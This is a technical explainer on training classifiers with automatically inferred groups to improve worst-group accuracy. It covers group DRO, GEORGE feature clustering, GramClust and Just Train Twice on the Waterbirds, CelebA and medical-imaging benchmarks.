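# Training classifiers on automatically inferred groups: methods and how much worst-group accuracy they recover

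## Worst-group accuracy and the missing group labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, or online comments into toxic and harmless. Developers usually judge it by average accuracy, the share of held-out examples it gets right. Average accuracy can be high even when the classifier fails on a small but recognisable part of the data, because that part has little effect on the average. Researchers therefore also divide the data into groups, usually one for each combination of a class and some other attribute (such as waterbirds photographed over land), and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group.

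Some training methods raise worst-group accuracy a great deal, but the best known needs a group label on every training example. Most datasets have no such labels, and often nobody knows which groups matter. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to do without the labels by having an algorithm infer the groups and then retraining on the result. How much inferred groups can help depends on why ordinary training neglects a group and on how much the true labels would help.

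### How 97% can hide 73%

The standard example is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto land or water scenes from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The background is therefore a spurious attribute, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A network that uses only the background will classify most of the training images correctly.

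In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network on these pictures in the ordinary way and measured its test accuracy on each group.

| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
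| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Weighting each accuracy by its group's share gives 0.730 × 99.3 + 0.220 × 96.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6, or about 97.3%, the average that Liu and colleagues report. The plain mean of the four accuracies is only 85.4%. In a thousand pictures mixed like the training set, the network makes about 27 mistakes, half of them on the two groups that make up 5% of the pictures. Classifying every waterbird on land correctly would raise the average by only 0.3 points.

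*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the same four group sizes with both the bird types and the backgrounds swapped, so the smallest group appears as landbirds on water. The original dataset paper clearly identifies the 56 images in that group as waterbirds on land.

Worst-group accuracy also misses some kinds of error. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the share of correct predictions for the class where that share is lowest. A model can become more accurate on a rare class by predicting it more often, so if that class is a disease, a larger share of the positive diagnoses will be wrong.

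### Hidden stratification

The makers of Waterbirds knew about the failure because they had built it in, but a similar one arose unplanned in medical imaging. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined an existing network for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, one of the conditions it detects. (AUC is the chance that the network scores a random positive image above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) A radiologist who reviewed the missed cases noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

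The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by hand, according to whether they showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the test cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a class contains unrecognised subsets and performance differs between them. This can occur without a shortcut like the drain. A hip-fracture network in the same study caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which numbered only 38 among 643. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, separate two causes of these differences. Some subsets are inherently hard because they look like another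 class, which limits how low any model's error can go. Others have higher error because they are rare and training optimises average performance. Group labels can close the second kind of gap but cannot reduce error below the limit set by the first.

The problem persists in newer types of model. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the performance of models that process images and text together collapses on particular medical findings.

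Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices, which are subsets, not given in advance, on which a model errs unusually often. *Domino* (2022) defines the task formally. Given a trained classifier and a labelled dataset, a method must return functions that assign examples to subgroups, and it succeeds if each truly underperforming subgroup has a function that identifies it with precision above a set threshold. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) also requires each slice to be coherent, so that a person can say what its examples have in common. The search normally runs on held-out data because a deep network fits its training data so closely that its mistakes there reveal little, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) rediscovered the chest-drain shortcut in two X-ray collections and traced much of a known performance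 gap between men and women to it. The gap was significant in the natural data but not when both sexes had drains equally often. Discovered slices can also mislead, because a model that fails on one often does not fail on the whole concept that the slice seems to show, according to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024). Searching a network's own features has a further drawback, described in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), because training pushes the network to discard the nuisance variation that may be causing the errors.

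### The two objectives

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all *n* training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct class, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, averages within each group first and then minimizes the largest of those averages:

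$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The size of a group, *n_g*, now affects only that group's own average. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land can determine the objective just as the 3,498 landbirds on land can. Computing the objective requires *g_i*, the group of example *i*, but the network does not receive the group as input at test time.

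Training on the maximum directly would mean jumping from one group to another whenever the lead changes. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight *q_g*, with the weights summing to one, and solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

where *L_g* is the average loss of group *g*. The solution is the same, since the maximizing weights put everything on the worst group. But the weights can now move gradually, alongside the network:

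1. Start with equal weights on all groups.
2. Pick a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw an example from it. Compute the loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the network, scaled by the group's current weight.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose two groups have constant losses of 1.5 and 0.2, and η is 0.01, the usual default. After a hundred draws from each, the first group's weight is e^1.3, or about 3.7, times the second's. In real training, the extra weight lowers the hard group's loss, and that group's share of the weight stops growing once another group has a higher loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the procedure converges for convex losses. Neural networks are not convex, so the support for using it on them is empirical.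 The procedure adds less than 5% to the running time.

A simpler alternative is to use fixed weights, with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In the same paper, this came close to group DRO on two image tasks (88.0% against 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds). On a language task, however, it scored 64.8%, below both group DRO (77.7%) and plain ERM (66.4%). Weights based only on size don't account for some groups being harder to fit than others of the same size.

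### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

A large network can memorise its training set. Every group's training loss is then near zero, so both objectives are already at their minimum, and the poor accuracy on rare groups shows up only on new data. Group DRO works if something stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways of doing this: a very strong ℓ2 penalty on large parameters (10,000 times the default strength for Waterbirds) and stopping training after a single pass through the data. The Waterbirds results below show worst-group accuracy on the training set before the arrow and on the test set after it.

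| Training setting | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% → 60.0% | 100.0% → 76.9% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 35.7% → 21.3% | 97.5% → 84.6% |
| One pass only | 7.1% → 6.7% | 74.2% → 86.0% |

Regularization on its own makes ERM's worst-group accuracy much lower. A regularized network can no longer fit every example, and with an average loss it loses accuracy mainly on the rare group. With group DRO, it loses a little accuracy on the common groups instead. The paper's text describes unregularized group DRO as no better than ERM. That is true on the face dataset CelebA, where both reach 41.1%, but on Waterbirds group DRO is clearly somewhat better. For the language model, early stopping helped but the penalty did not.

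Some overfitting remains even under the strong penalty. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. A further correction adds *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's size and *C* is tuned. This increases the loss more for small groups, so training gives them more weight. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy dropped from 96.6% to 93.7%.

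*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets in which training and deployment differ, repeats the warning that group DRO does not work once the training loss has vanished. Using known groups did not help on its wildlife photographs, where each camera location was a group and the test set contained new locations. Group DRO scored 23.9 on the benchmark's main measure, and ERM scored 31.0.

### The four standard benchmarks

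Most work on inferred groups reports results on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to tell whether the hair is blond. Gender is the spurious attribute, since about 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), since 76% of the training pairs that have one are contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments, and the task is to tell whether a comment is toxic. The spurious attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities. Combining each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

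The sizes below come from Yang and colleagues and the accuracies from Liu and colleagues, who took the group DRO results for the first three datasets from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Training / validation examples | Smallest training group | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 / 1,199 | 56 (1.2%), waterbirds on land | 72.6% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 162,770 / 19,867 | 1,387 (0.9%), blond men | 47.2% | 88.9% |
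| MultiNLI | 206,175 / 82,462 | 1,521 (0.7%), entailment with negation | 67.9% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 148,304 / 24,278 | 1,003 (0.7%), one of the 16 overlapping groups | 57.4% | 69.9% |

Studies divide CivilComments into groups in more than one way. Group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups (toxic or non-toxic comments, with or without any mention of an identity) and evaluated it on the 16 overlapping ones. Idrissi and colleagues use a four-group version with 269,038 training comments. Its smallest group, toxic comments that mention no identity, has 12,731.

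The smallest group does not always have the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, ERM correctly classifies 80.4% of the rare entailments with negation and has its lowest accuracy on neutral pairs with negation.

The gap that a method is reported to recover is usually the difference between the last two columns. This measure is less reliable than it looks because ERM accuracy depends heavily on tuning. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty on Waterbirds, at one batch size. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations, including different batch sizes, and got ERM up to 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Their group DRO reached 87.1% and 86.9%, respectively. The 1.6-point gap on Waterbirds is smaller than the run-to-run variation of group DRO itself, so the share recovered would mean very little. On MultiNLI, the gap was still about 10 points.

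Group DRO isn't a strict upper limit on worst-group accuracy either, although Liu and colleagues treat it as one. Idrissi and colleagues also discarded training examples until all groups were as small as the smallest, then ran ERM on the rest. This crude method reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, two points above their group DRO result.

### Four levels of access to group labels

Worst-group accuracies are comparable only between methods that had access to the same group labels. Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings, in which group labels are available for both training and validation data, for validation data alone, or for neither. The second setting covers two quite different practices, so it is better to count four settings.

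Under full group supervision, every training example has a group label. Group DRO needs these labels, which are expensive to collect. For CivilComments, annotators have to mark every identity mentioned in each comment.

At the next lower level of supervision, only a held-out validation set has group labels, and the method fits part of the model on that set. It usually does this by last-layer retraining, which keeps the trained network's features fixed and refits the final linear classifier on the labelled examples. For Waterbirds, this reduces the number of images that need group labels from 4,795 to 1,199.

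At the third level, the same validation labels are used only to choose settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training. Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra weight on a first model's mistakes, belongs here, as do most results that papers describe as needing no group labels in training, including the ERM figures above. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO, averaged over the four benchmarks. *ExMap* (2024), like many papers, puts second- and third-level methods under one heading in its comparison, although fitting a classifier on group labels makes far more use of them than choosing its settings does.

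At the last level, a method uses no group labels before the final test. GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, clusters a network's features and uses the clusters both for training and for choosing the model. Even then, a benchmark's design can reveal information about the groups. The Waterbirds validation set has each kind of bird half on land and half on water, unlike the training set, so average accuracy on it gives the rare combinations more weight than their share of the training data would. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it on purpose, to get stable comparisons, and warn that tuning on a skewed set, which most practitioners would have, is likely to be harder and noisier.

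## Finding groups by clustering a model's features

A network that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds also keeps some information about the background in its internal activations. If pictures with different backgrounds produce different enough activations, a clustering algorithm, which sorts points into sets of near neighbours, can recover the groups without group labels. GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues first published in 2020, builds on this idea, and many later methods change only one or two of its parts.

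### GEORGE step by step

GEORGE trains two networks. The first only supplies features for the clustering, and the second is the classifier that people will use.

1. Train a network on the class labels with ERM.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the linear classifier.
3. Reduce these activations to one or two numbers per example. One way is UMAP, an algorithm that lays points out in a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The other is to keep only the "loss component", the example's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. This gives how far the example lies on the right or wrong side.
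4. Within each class, fit a Gaussian mixture, which models the points as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds and assigns each point to its likeliest cloud. Try every number of clouds from 2 to 10 and keep the one with the best silhouette score.
5. Split each cluster into five. Keep a piece as a cluster of its own if its silhouette score is higher than the same points had before the split, and if it isn't too small.
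6. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as the groups.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

which is close to 1 deep inside a tight, isolated cluster and negative for a point that would fit better elsewhere. The score needs no group labels, so GEORGE can use it to choose both the number of clusters and the features in step 3.

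Step 5, over-clustering, is meant to find small clusters, which standard algorithms often missed even when they were well separated. These clusters are often the rare groups that a classifier gets wrong. Simply increasing the number of clusters can lower worst-group accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues used U-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and 95% of the eights are missing. Worst-group accuracy was 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five and 90.8% with a hundred, when the clusters were meaningless fragments.

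On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two best-known benchmarks, the loss component had a better silhouette score than UMAP, so the method grouped examples into intervals according to how well the first network had done on each one. It skipped over-clustering because that makes odd cuts in one-dimensional data. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to just picking out the examples the network got wrong, but call it crude but effective where rare groups have far higher error rates.

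The procedure takes two to three times as long as ERM. Nearly all of that time goes to the two training runs, since clustering took about a minute on Waterbirds and 17 minutes on CelebA.

### Why an accuracy gap implies separable features

A network's prediction is a fixed function of its features, so if two subclasses had the same distribution in feature space, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and a larger gap means that they differ more.

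Sohoni and colleagues illustrate this with a class made of two equally large subclasses. A model's training accuracy is 90% on the first and 60% on the second. If we split the class into the examples the model gets right and those it gets wrong, the first subclass makes up 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, of the correct examples, and the second makes up 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 80%, of the mistakes. A random split would give 50% in both cases.

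This is harder when the weaker subclass is rare. If it makes up only 5% of the class, like waterbirds on land, it contributes 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020 to the class's error rate, while the common subclass contributes 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The rare subclass then accounts for only 17% of the mistakes. That is over three times its share of the class, but most of the inferred group still comes from the common subclass.

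The example also requires a gap on the training data, which disappears when a network fits its training set perfectly. For Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE therefore takes its features from a network trained with the strong ℓ2 penalty that Sagawa and colleagues used. The penalty pushes examples further apart along the loss direction, which makes the network better for finding groups, even though it would make a poor final classifier.

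### What the theory proves

The theoretical argument for GEORGE starts from a model in which each example has a list of two-valued attributes, such as bird type and background type, and each combination of values is a subclass. Each attribute generates a numerical feature with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and a fixed function turns the features into the picture. The class label depends on only some of the attributes, and the others create the hidden subclasses.

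A case with two features shows how ERM can fail under this model. Most examples of the positive class lie near the point (4, 4), but a small share α lie near (−4, 2). The negative class is the mirror image, with most examples near (−4, −4) and a share α near (4, −2). A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. As α shrinks, ERM approaches equal weights, because these suit the common examples best. With weights of 1 and 1, a common positive example scores 8, but a rare one scores −4 + 2 = −2 and is classified as negative. Group DRO instead moves towards weights in the proportion −1 to 4, which give both positive subclasses a score of 12. Sohoni and colleagues prove that as α and the spread of each subclass go to zero together, accuracy on the rare subclasses goes to zero for ERM and to 100% for group DRO.

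Theorem 1 in the GEORGE paper shows that if the subclass labels are unknown but each subclass is a different Gaussian in feature space, a version of GEORGE comes within roughly 1/√*n* of the lowest achievable worst-subclass loss, where *n* is the number of training examples. Training with the true subclass labels would give the same rate.

This version uses soft assignments, meaning that an example can count partly towards several subclasses. To estimate the loss on subclass *c*, it averages over the whole class with the weights

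$$w(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \text{class of } c)}$$

An example counts three times if its type is three times as common in subclass *c* as in the class overall. With the correct weights, the weighted average of the examples' losses is an unbiased estimate of the subclass's loss, even without identifying which examples belong to *c*. The weights have to be estimated from the data, and the proof relies on an existing algorithm that can learn a mixture of Gaussians accurately enough to do this.

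The theorem assumes that the number of subclasses is known, that the loss and the classifier do not change too abruptly, and that the classifier's parameters are bounded. Its most important assumption is that the true features can be recovered from the image.

Real data can violate all of these assumptions except perhaps the bounds on the classifier. A network's penultimate features need not be Gaussian, and they depend on the architecture. On the digits, a small convolutional network separated the subclasses well, but a fully connected one did not. The number of subclasses is unknown, so GEORGE estimates it from the silhouette score. The theorem also doesn't cover the hard assignments used in the experiments, which put each example in exactly one cluster and were chosen because they had worked better in preliminary tests.

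Rare groups also weaken the guarantee. Part of the proof bounds the error in a subclass's estimated loss by 3*M*/π times the error in the estimated distributions, where *M* is the largest possible loss and π is the estimated share of the smallest subclass. For the 1.2% of Waterbirds images that show waterbirds on land, 3/π is about 250. An error of half a percentage point in the distributions then pushes the bound above *M*, making it uninformative. The theorem explains why clustering could work as well as true labels, but only experiments can justify using it on real images.

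### How closely the clusters match the true groups

For each poorly performing group, Sohoni and colleagues took the cluster that matched it best on the training data and measured that cluster's precision (the share of the cluster that belongs to the group) and recall (the share of the group that the cluster caught). The stated share of runs reached at least the values below. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion images, and the BiT row uses features from a different network.

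| Dataset | Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs reaching both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| CelebA, BiT features | Blond men | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% |
| U-MNIST | Eights | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| ISIC | Benign, no coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
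| ISIC | Benign, needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |

With the standard features, the clusters on Waterbirds and CelebA contain nearly all of the rare group but also many other examples. For waterbirds on land, the figures imply that one cluster holds about 51 of the 56 images, along with some 220 images of waterbirds on water. The rare images therefore make up 19% of the cluster, compared with 5% of their class. That was enough to raise worst-group accuracy substantially, though by much less than true group labels do.

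On CelebA, the clustering concentrated the rare group much less. The cluster contains about 1,200 of the 1,387 blond men in the training set, but also about 7,500 blond women, so men make up only 14% of it, compared with 6% of all blond people in the training set. Group DRO averages the loss over the whole cluster, so about 86% of any extra weight it gives the cluster goes to women. The network can then lower the cluster's loss a good deal by classifying the women better, without classifying the men much better.

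On CelebA, two simpler ways of forming groups gave better results than these clusters. One used the two classes as the groups, and the other split each class at random into groups the same sizes as the true ones. Neither grouping contains any information about gender, but only about 15% of the faces are blond, so group DRO can give blond people, including men, more weight just by treating the classes separately. GEORGE's gain over ERM on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that its clusters found anything useful there.

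Mixed clusters also understate how bad a failure is. The ERM network on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 40.3%, but its accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%. On Waterbirds, the two figures were 63.3% and 76.8%. The cluster figures are still much closer to the worst-group accuracies than the average accuracies are (95.7% on CelebA and 97.3% on Waterbirds), so a developer could at least have seen from the clusters that something was wrong.

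On the digits, the error was in the opposite direction, with accuracy of 92.3% on the worst cluster and 93.9% on the worst labelled group. The clustering had often found a small set of sevens written with a bar through the stem, on which accuracy was below 90%. The dataset's labels did not mark these as a separate group.

An experiment in language-model training tests more directly whether accurate clusters matter. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that uses each example's cluster label. On a set of film ratings, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gain shrank as random labels replaced more of the cluster labels, and disappeared when all were random. The task is quite different from protecting a rare group, but the experiment changes only the quality of the clusters, which comparisons between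 datasets cannot do.

### Clustering pretrained embeddings

Sohoni and colleagues also tried features from BiT, a network that other researchers had trained on a very large collection of images. They ran the CelebA pictures through BiT, which gives 2,048 numbers for each picture, and clustered the pictures by those numbers with *k*-means. This algorithm assigns every point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats.

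These clusters matched the true groups much better. The one that best matched blond men had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.68, which implies that it contained about 940 blond men and 70 blond women. Among people who were not blond, the clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy. Retraining on these clusters gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, close to the result with true group labels.

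It is less certain that the pure cluster of blond men was the reason. In the original 2020 version, Sohoni and colleagues reported a precision of only 0.15 and a recall of 0.98 for that cluster, yet nearly the same worst-group accuracy, 86.0%. The revised version doesn't explain the change. If the earlier figures were right, a pure cluster of blond men was not necessary, and the clean split between men and women in the other class may explain much of the result.

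On the other three datasets, BiT features did worse than the ERM network's. On the digits, the eights never formed their own cluster. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that the clustering needed task-specific information. A general-purpose network mostly encodes what makes pictures look different. In photographs of faces, gender is one of the biggest differences, and it also defines the groups in CelebA. An eight does not stand out much from other digits, but a network trained to tell low digits from high ones may place it unusually close to the decision boundary because the training data contained so few eights.

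BiT clusters had much lower silhouette scores than ERM clusters on every dataset, including CelebA, where BiT features worked best. Choosing features by silhouette score, GEORGE's own criterion, would therefore have meant rejecting the better features on CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a small validation set with group labels could be used to choose between them, but GEORGE is meant to work without one.

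Another option is to use both sources of information. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) does this for medical images with a simplified version of Domino, the slice discovery method. It fits a Gaussian mixture to embeddings from a general-purpose network, such as CLIP, together with the predictions of the classifier under study. The embeddings can pick up artefacts unrelated to the diagnosis, while the predictions carry the information about the task. A single parameter sets the weight given to the predictions.

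### Skin lesions: a harder group that retraining did not help

The ISIC archive is a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. About half of the benign images, all from a single source, show a brightly coloured patch next to the lesion. The patch makes these images very easy to classify as benign, which inflates the overall score.

GEORGE's clusters separated the images with a patch from those without one almost perfectly. (The recall of 0.59 in the table is low only because the images without a patch fell into several clusters. Merging these brings recall above 0.97.) In 70% of the runs, the clustering also split the benign images without a patch into groups that nobody had defined in advance. At least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that doctors had trouble diagnosing and had to biopsy, compared with under 7%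 in each of the others.

The table gives the AUC for telling each benign group from the malignant lesions.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, needed a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.922 | 0.875 |
| GEORGE | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| Group DRO, true patch labels | 0.923 | 0.875 |

ERM's overall AUC was 0.957, so it did perform worse on the biopsy group, but retraining did not improve its performance there. The 2020 version of the paper had reported a small improvement, from 0.872 to 0.881 over five runs, with overlapping confidence intervals. The revised version used ten runs and found no improvement.

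Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently hard to classify. Even with the true patch labels, group DRO could not significantly reduce the training loss on the images without a patch, although its objective targets that loss. This is only indirect evidence for the biopsy group, since nobody trained on true biopsy labels. But GEORGE's clusters isolated that group fairly well in most runs, and the average result still didn't improve.

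Finding the cluster is useful even if it doesn't lead to a better model. A clinic that picked a single decision threshold from the overall results would get worse performance than it expected on the lesions that are hardest to diagnose. If it knows about the cluster, it can account for those lesions when it sets the threshold.

Some recent medical work focuses on this diagnostic use. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that performance often differs little across recorded attributes such as age and sex because they don't capture what makes a case difficult, so it searches for subgroups by clustering instead. It tests this search by adding artificial artefacts to some images, so that the correct subgroups are known. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also looks for subgroups in medical images with incomplete records, and presents its method as a step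 before robust training, not a replacement for it.

### Later clustering methods

Later methods mostly differ from GEORGE in what they cluster and when. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021) still clusters features but replaces group DRO with weights for each cluster. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) clusters the network's outputs within each class during the first one or two passes through the data, when the network has learned the shortcut and little else. It then samples small clusters more often and large ones less often. It picks the clustering time that gives the highest recall on a group-labelled validation set. ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image drove each prediction, since predictions based on a shortcut should leave a different pattern.

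Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, cluster images by visual style. Their method, GramClust, trains an image network called VGG-19 for a single pass and takes the activations of one of its deep layers. At each position in the image, the layer has a set of channels that respond to different visual patterns. GramClust multiplies every pair of channels together and averages the products over all positions:

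$$G = \frac{1}{M}\,\phi^{\top}\phi$$

Here φ is the table of activations, with one row per position (*M* in total) and one column per channel. The result, a Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together but not where. It therefore describes textures and colours better than shapes, which is why programs that copy a painting's style onto a photograph use it. GramClust shortens each matrix by random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and divides the training set into two clusters with *k*-means. Combining the two clusters with the two classes gives four groups for group DRO.

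Unlike GEORGE, GramClust clusters both classes together. This probably makes the rare groups easier to find. Among waterbirds alone, the 56 images with a land background form a tiny cluster of the kind standard algorithms miss. When both classes are clustered together, those images join 3,498 images of landbirds on land, and the algorithm only has to separate two large sets of images by background.

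The clusters agreed with the true backgrounds for 93.41% of the images in the balanced Waterbirds validation set, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreements were over ambiguous pictures, such as land scenes with a lot of water in them. If the same error rate held evenly across the training set, the inferred group for waterbirds on land would still contain mostly wrong images, with about 52 correct ones and 70 waterbirds on water. Its precision would be about 0.43, more than twice GEORGE's 0.19. When the settings were also chosen using inferred groups, worst-group accuracy was 85.3% on Waterbirds and 80.3% on CelebA.

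Roburin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the Gram matrices. On CelebA, replacing them with the mean and variance of each channel lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.9% to 69.8% under matched settings, but on Waterbirds it made no difference. They also report much lower results for penultimate-layer features, 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA. These figures are identical to GEORGE's published results, and GEORGE clustered the loss component within each class. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the Gram matrices and how much from clustering the classes together.

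Two papers from 2026 argue against fixing the groups before training the final classifier. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) builds the grouping into a tree-shaped classifier. Each example follows a path to a leaf, which gives both the predicted class and a group based on how difficult the example was, so no separate clustering is needed.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that clusters from a separate first model reflect that model's features and may not suit the features the second model learns. ProME instead takes its groups from an earlier stage of the same training run. It represents each class by a prototype, the average of the features of that class's examples. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the closest other prototype, so a low margin suggests that the shortcut points to the wrong class.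 ProME splits the training data at the median margin and penalizes the network if the classifier that works best on one half differs from the one that works best on the other.

A median split cannot give high precision for rare groups. On Waterbirds, the two rare groups contain 240 of the 4,795 training images, so even if all 240 were in the low-margin half, they would make up only 10% of it. ProME relies on the two halves having different mixtures of examples, and neither half needs to match a true group. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% over their benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. This 3.1-point difference does not measure what the inferred groups contribute, because ProME also refits its last layer on group-labelled validation data and the earlier results come from other papers with their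 own experimental settings.

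## Finding groups from a model's mistakes

On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE ended up sorting training examples mainly by how well a first network had classified them. A simpler approach skips the clustering and uses the network's mistakes directly. If a network has learned to classify birds by their background, it will misclassify most waterbirds on land, so giving its mistakes more weight in a second training run should help that group. Methods based on this idea differ in how they produce the mistakes and how they use them to train the second network.

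### Just Train Twice

The best-known version is Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the class labels with ERM, but stop after a limited number of epochs, *T*. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)
2. Run this network on the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples are the error set, *E*.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
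4. Train a second network on this larger set, again with ERM.

The second network therefore minimizes

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y)\ + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

With an upweighting factor λ of 1, this is ordinary ERM.

The first network has to stop training early because fitting the whole training set would leave the error set empty. But if it stops too early, its mistakes give little information about the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was high for *T* between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. On the other three benchmarks, which are much larger, one or two epochs were enough. The two networks share most of their other settings, including, on Waterbirds, the same strong ℓ2 penalty that GEORGE uses. The method depends heavily on the group-labelled validation set that Liu and colleagues used to choose these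 settings.

### What the error set contains

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, so it had about 257 images in total (49 / 0.191). Liu and colleagues also report how much more common each group was in the error set than in the training data, which gives approximate counts for the other groups.

The best upweighting factor for Waterbirds was 100, so the second network trained on about 25,700 copies of error-set images and one copy of each of the other 4,538 images.

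| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of training before | Share of training after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16.2% |

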